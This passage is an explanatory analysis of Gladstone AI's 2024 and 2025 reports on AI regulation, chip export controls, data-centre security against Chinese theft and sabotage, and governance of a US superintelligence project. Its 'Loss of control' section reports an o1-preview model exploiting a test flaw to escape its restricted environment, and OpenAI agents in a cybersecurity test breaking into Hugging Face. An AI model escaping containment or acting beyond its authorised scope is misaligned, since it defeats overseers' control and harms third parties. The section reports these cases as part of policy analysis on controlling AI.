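| Treaty, international agency and chip controls | US export controls on chips | No treaty or agency, and looser chip rules in some respects |

These similarities do not show that Gladstone influenced the policies. Biden signed his order four days before Gladstone submitted its first survey to the State Department. SB 53 grew out of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which a state senator introduced the month before Gladstone published its plan. Trump's June order does not mention Gladstone, and Conner traces it to Mythos.

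Gladstone may still have had some informal influence, because the Harris brothers have briefed officials since 2021. But licensing and compute thresholds were familiar ideas by 2024, and Mowshowitz described the plan's tiers as the standard design, so officials could easily have come up with similar measures without reading the plan.

### Open-weight models from abroad

Allen also objected to the proposed ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. He sympathised with the concern but pointed out that US law would not apply abroad, and asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe. He was right about the problem, which is not limited to Europe. The Center for American Progress counts two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among the developers of frontier models, and both have published model weights for anyone to download.

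A ban that applied only in the United States would therefore have stopped American releases and left the Chinese ones available. Gladstone could answer that foreign developers learn from American releases, so a ban would slow them too. Mowshowitz thought in 2024 that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, partly through open models. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Chinese companies build their own frontier models, although they may still learn from the answers of closed American models.

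The Fable 5 episode showed the same weakness on a small scale. The models that could write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department's letter did not cover.

A ban would also be hard to defend in American courts. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

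### China and the supply of chips

Mowshowitz's question about why China would join a regime designed to restrict its chips still has no answer. No treaty limits training compute, and nobody has set up the International AI Agency that Gladstone proposed. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that was a much easier promise to make because neither country had to give up chips or stop training models.

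The United States has loosened some of its controls. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have capped chip exports country by country and brought model weights under export control. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying that it stifled innovation. It also runs a programme to promote American AI exports. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of simply approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

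In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The arrangement included no Chinese commitment to limit training. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so roughly 1,100 of them would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training in 18 months. A single large order would exceed the limit Gladstone had in mind.

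## What did the 2025 report say about securing a superintelligence project?

Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a government-backed US project to build superintelligence would need to succeed. It concludes that China could far too easily steal from or disable the existing labs and data centres, and that the US should fix this whether or not it launches a project.

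### How the brothers investigated

Several people had already predicted or called for a national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MEI, a Washington think tank.

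The Harris brothers spent 12 months on the practical problems and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers, data centre builders and people who had run hacking operations for governments. In November 2024 they toured a working data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a visit to one site can't show how common they are.

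Harris and Harris blacked out many passages and randomised the length of the gaps. Some gaps sensibly hide the details of an attack, but others hide the proposed remedy, or what the United States should do to slow China down, so readers cannot judge whether that advice would work. The brothers told TIME's Billy Perrigo that an unredacted copy had circulated in the White House before publication on 22 April 2025. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the White House did not comment.

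### Has China already penetrated the labs?

The report's boldest claim is that all US frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to their secrets through spies or hackers. The claim rests largely on the judgement of a former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence. Other interviewees described weak security. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers that two flaws, which together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, went unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated.

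The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are narrower:

- A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms.
- A Chinese hacking group sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees.
- Hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened encrypted customer data.

Only the Google case is a known theft from a company that builds frontier models. The phishing was an attempt, and the Microsoft breach exposed a cloud provider's customers. The brothers also told Perrigo that an attacker had stolen intellectual property from a top US company's AI data centre, but they named neither the company nor the attacker.

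China certainly has the means to penetrate AI labs. Lin (2026), in testimony to the same US-China commission, quoted a former FBI director's estimate that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one. Greg Allen of CSIS pointed out to Perrigo that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. It is therefore reasonable to plan as if China has penetrated some labs, but the published evidence does not support the claim that it has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them.

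The brothers also now make a stronger claim about their earlier interviews. In 2024 they publicised a warning that foreign states would probably succeed in stealing the weights of leading models, if they had not already. They now write that lab insiders had told them such theft was happening regularly.

### Sabotage and Chinese parts

One special forces operator thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre. Harris and Harris put the cost at $20,000 to $30,000 and valued the site at $2 billion. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers say the cheapest versions of the attack are also cheap to block.

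Nobody tested the attack, and the figures are rough. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the brothers spoke of a $10 billion facility. But the imbalance would remain even if the attack cost ten times as much. The Information's *Why Data Centers Want James Bond–Style Security Consultants* gives the general picture some independent support. It describes a consultant who broke into a data centre as a test and left without being caught, although guards stopped his colleague.

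Repairs take so long because many parts are on back order for years. Chinese factories make a large share of these parts, and Harris and Harris expect China to delay deliveries if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. They also warn that Chinese manufacturers could make parts that can be used to spy on or disable equipment, and say that someone has already done this with electrical transformers. Their source for the transformer claim is a CBN News story, which is weak support for something Jeremie Harris told the podcast "we know".

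Another weak point is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and runs even when the server is off. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70% of them. The brothers expect China to try to compromise ASPEED because its chips have such deep access to so many servers, though they give no evidence that China has done so. They want a simple American replacement that outsiders can easily inspect, with government purchase guarantees to create demand.

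The 2025 report recommends making as many critical parts as possible in the United States, which it admits would take years. In the meantime, it says, people with experience of attacking such sites should help design new ones. The goal is to make attacks difficult enough that the United States can tell who was responsible and threaten to retaliate, even though the sites won't be impenetrable.

### How much security would be enough?

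Harris and Harris use a 2024 scale from RAND, a US research organisation, as their starting point for protection against theft. The scale sorts defences for model weights by the attackers they should withstand.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in most of their standard operations |
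| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

The brothers think superintelligence would need SL5, which means keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, inspecting devices routinely and formally verifying key hardware. It also requires blocking side-channel attacks, which extract information from signals such as a computer's radio emissions or power use. The brothers watched someone demonstrate how to work out the structure of a small AI model from its power consumption alone. They think some states may be able to steal weights this way, but their evidence is redacted, and the demonstration recovered only the model's structure, which contains much less information than its weights.

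An AI security expert told Gladstone that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take 1.5 to 2 years and a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Several teams studying whether existing data centres could be upgraded to SL5 had tentatively concluded that they couldn't.

If work had started when the brothers published, SL4 would have been ready between October 2026 and April 2027. Federal guidance was still in draft in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also finds that AI data centres are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, and that security is easier to build in from the start.

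RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers more hope for one part of the problem, running finished models securely. It describes a design that builders could use today with proven technology. But the design relies on fixed software, few connections and restricted access, so it would hardly suit researchers who are still training a model and changing its code.

RAND's 2024 security scale covers theft but not sabotage. Harris and Harris argue that a project in a race needs protection from both. If an attacker disabled the project's secure data centre, work would have to stop or move to a less secure site, where the model weights would be easier to steal.

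### Vetting the staff

Spies can benefit from stealing research ideas, even without a model's weights. Lab researchers told the Harris brothers that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. The brothers cite DeepSeek, whose V3 model combined three fairly simple new techniques. The example supports their point that ideas are valuable, but DeepSeek published those techniques, so it also shows that Chinese developers can make such advances themselves.

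The brothers' greatest worry about staff is coercion. Former intelligence officers told them that China pressures researchers abroad through relatives at home, starting with a family member's healthcare or career and going as far as imprisonment. The officers said this pressure targets people of Chinese origin, including some US citizens. A senior researcher estimated that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. The brothers cite no case of a lab employee giving up secrets under such pressure.

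Gladstone AI recommends background checks that are faster and more thorough than ordinary security clearances, along with continuous monitoring of employees and their communications. An executive order would protect labs from lawsuits when they dismiss people who fail the checks. To keep foreign talent, the government would expand a programme that helps its national laboratories hire non-citizens.

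Vetting people by ancestry or family ties would punish them for what a foreign government might do to their relatives. It could also drive away researchers the labs can't easily replace. Jeremie Harris himself said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that this kind of reasoning can be dangerous, and cited the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. He called Chinese people the main victims of the coercion and praised Chinese researchers' contributions to American AI, but said the risk was real and somebody had to report it. Nathan Labenz, the host, responded that the proposed surveillance was starting to sound a lot more like China.

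The brothers' answer justifies precautions, but it doesn't justify treating ancestry as evidence against someone. Rules that applied to everyone with access to the same secrets would be fairer, and would also catch spies with no ties to China. The brothers don't say how a vetting office should weigh family ties, so it is hard to tell how far their system would avoid discrimination.

### Power, chips and export controls

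The brothers thought the United States could quickly build 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas-fired power for a single site if it set aside concerns about carbon emissions. Five gigawatts would run millions of H100 chips, since each uses about 1,340 watts in a common server configuration and cooling and other overheads add as much as 30%.

5,000,000,000 W ÷ (1,340 W × 1.3) ≈ 2.9 million H100s

That is about four times the computing power Epoch AI attributes to the New Carlisle site. In December 2024, Energy Department officials told the Harris brothers that nobody could assemble more than 1 GW in one place within the next couple of years. The brothers guessed that the officials were counting only low-carbon sources. But in September 2026, Epoch AI put the computing equipment in the largest operating AI data centre at 946 MW, much closer to the department's figure than to the brothers'.

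The 2025 report's main recommendation on power is to exempt secure AI sites from environmental reviews and limit the lawsuits that can delay them. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) proposed similar measures to the government and also tied faster permits to better security.

Chips are a different bottleneck. The brothers estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make the silicon for 11.5 million H100s a year at its Arizona plant, a rate that would fill the 5 GW site in three months. But a chip must then go through packaging, which connects it to memory and power, and TSMC did almost all of that work in Taiwan. A Chinese invasion could cut off the supply. Harris and Harris therefore want the government to support packaging plants in the United States, possibly by guaranteeing to buy their output.

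They also want tighter export controls. At the time, the United States blocked sales to listed companies, and Chinese firms got around the list by using subsidiaries. The brothers would allow sales only to approved buyers and ban broader categories of hardware. They found a loophole in Biden's country caps, since rescinded, which limited some countries to 50,000 advanced chips but did not count orders of fewer than 1,700. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,699 chips each could have exceeded the cap.

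### The case for hurrying

The brothers wanted construction of a secure data centre to begin within months, because lab employees expected AI to take over much of their work soon. Insiders said AI had written as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025 and would have written 75% by the end of the year. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, which fits the direction of the forecast. But the brothers did not name the insiders' lab, so outsiders can't check whether it reached 75% on time. The share of code is also a poor measure of how much research AI can do alone, since about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

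AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) rejects the premise that AGI is close. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, sees the claim as part of the companies' pitch to investors. Harris and Harris answer that new power plants and chip factories would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away, as the fibre-optic cables of the dot-com boom were. That is a fair defence of the construction, but not of the surveillance or the operations against China.

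### Loss of control

A secure project could still fail if the AI did not obey the people who built it. Harris and Harris discussed this with 12 current or former researchers at frontier labs, whose estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence typically ranged from 10% to 80%. This wide range mostly shows how much the researchers disagree. Those with a financial stake in a lab gave similar answers to those without one, which Harris and Harris take as evidence that the worry is not a ploy to win favourable regulation. But a group of 12 is too small to reveal anything except a very large difference between the two sets of answers.

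Gladstone had better evidence about how AI models behave than it had in 2024. OpenAI had published a test in which its o1-preview model faced a hacking exercise that failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testers' setup and used it to leave its restricted environment and get the answer. It was still pursuing its assigned task, so this is evidence of weak containment more than of hostile aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

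Harris and Harris want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to jointly approve major decisions, including whether to start a risky training run. A full-time control officer would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over development and deployment. Researchers would have legal protection if they contradicted their managers' assurances about safety.

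The brothers leave open how many people must approve a decision and which decisions count as major. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is more specific. It proposes risk thresholds at which work must stop, and a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to refuse a training run. This arrangement would be slower, but a project leader in a hurry would find the board harder to overrule than an officer on the staff.

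### Who would run the project?

Even a secure and obedient superintelligence would give great power to the few people in charge of it. Harris and Harris suggest borrowing from the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which has to balance speed, secrecy and democratic control. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, and nobody would use a highly persuasive model alone. The project would halt after a serious security breach, or if its safeguards against abuse of power were close to failing.

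The brothers would have the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security, supervise the project overall and leave daily work to the labs. Private investors would pay for much of the development and share the profits from any models that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which earn investors nothing.

The 2025 report recommends that the United States first actively slow China's progress and secure the existing labs, and only then push ahead with superintelligence, because China could steal whatever an unprotected lab achieved. The report says the project would need offensive operations against its rivals from the first day, but most of the passages on how to delay China are redacted.

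Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid for dominance would provoke rivals to sabotage it and could escalate into a wider conflict. They expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because the others could disable its project. The Harris brothers agree that China would notice a project of this size and try to disrupt it, but reply that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction. That may be true, but a government that attacks Chinese projects from the start gives China a reason to retaliate much earlier.

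Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that the paper was right about the need to slow a rival. But his intelligence contacts doubted that a country could secure its data centres against criminals while leaving them open to sabotage by other states, because states often train and equip criminal groups.

Labenz would rather try to reach an agreement with China. Jeremie Harris answered that no deal was possible until each side could verify what the other was doing, which would take tamper-proof chips that don't yet exist. His brother thought success unlikely but would still spend a few billion dollars on the attempt.

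### From slowing the race to winning it

In 2024, Gladstone wanted to slow the race to build advanced AI with a legal limit on the computing power used for training and, eventually, an international agency to extend the rules to other countries. The 2025 report includes no such limit, and its top priority is for the United States to gain and keep a substantial lead over China.

Perrigo notes that the Harris brothers argue neither for nor against a national project, but Labenz took their findings as a warning against one, while others asked the brothers why they were promoting it. Edouard Harris called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". The report opens by calling superintelligence a historic opportunity for America, so it is not neutral about the race itself.

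In both reports, the brothers want time to learn how to control very capable AI. In 2024 they hoped to gain it by holding every developer back, and in 2025 by holding China back while American labs improved their security. The 2025 plan works only if the United States is willing to give up part of its lead for safety. The brothers argued in 2024 that competitors seldom do this, and they still expect pressure to deploy systems before anyone has solved the control problem.

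Beall, their former co-author, gave a similar account to a House committee in June 2025. He described two races with China, a familiar one for commercial and military advantage and an unprecedented one towards superintelligence (Beall, 2025). The brothers told The Cognitive Revolution that they had spent about six months working out which security measures would be practical for a real project. They were also keeping a list of protections that builders must include from the start because adding them later would be too hard.
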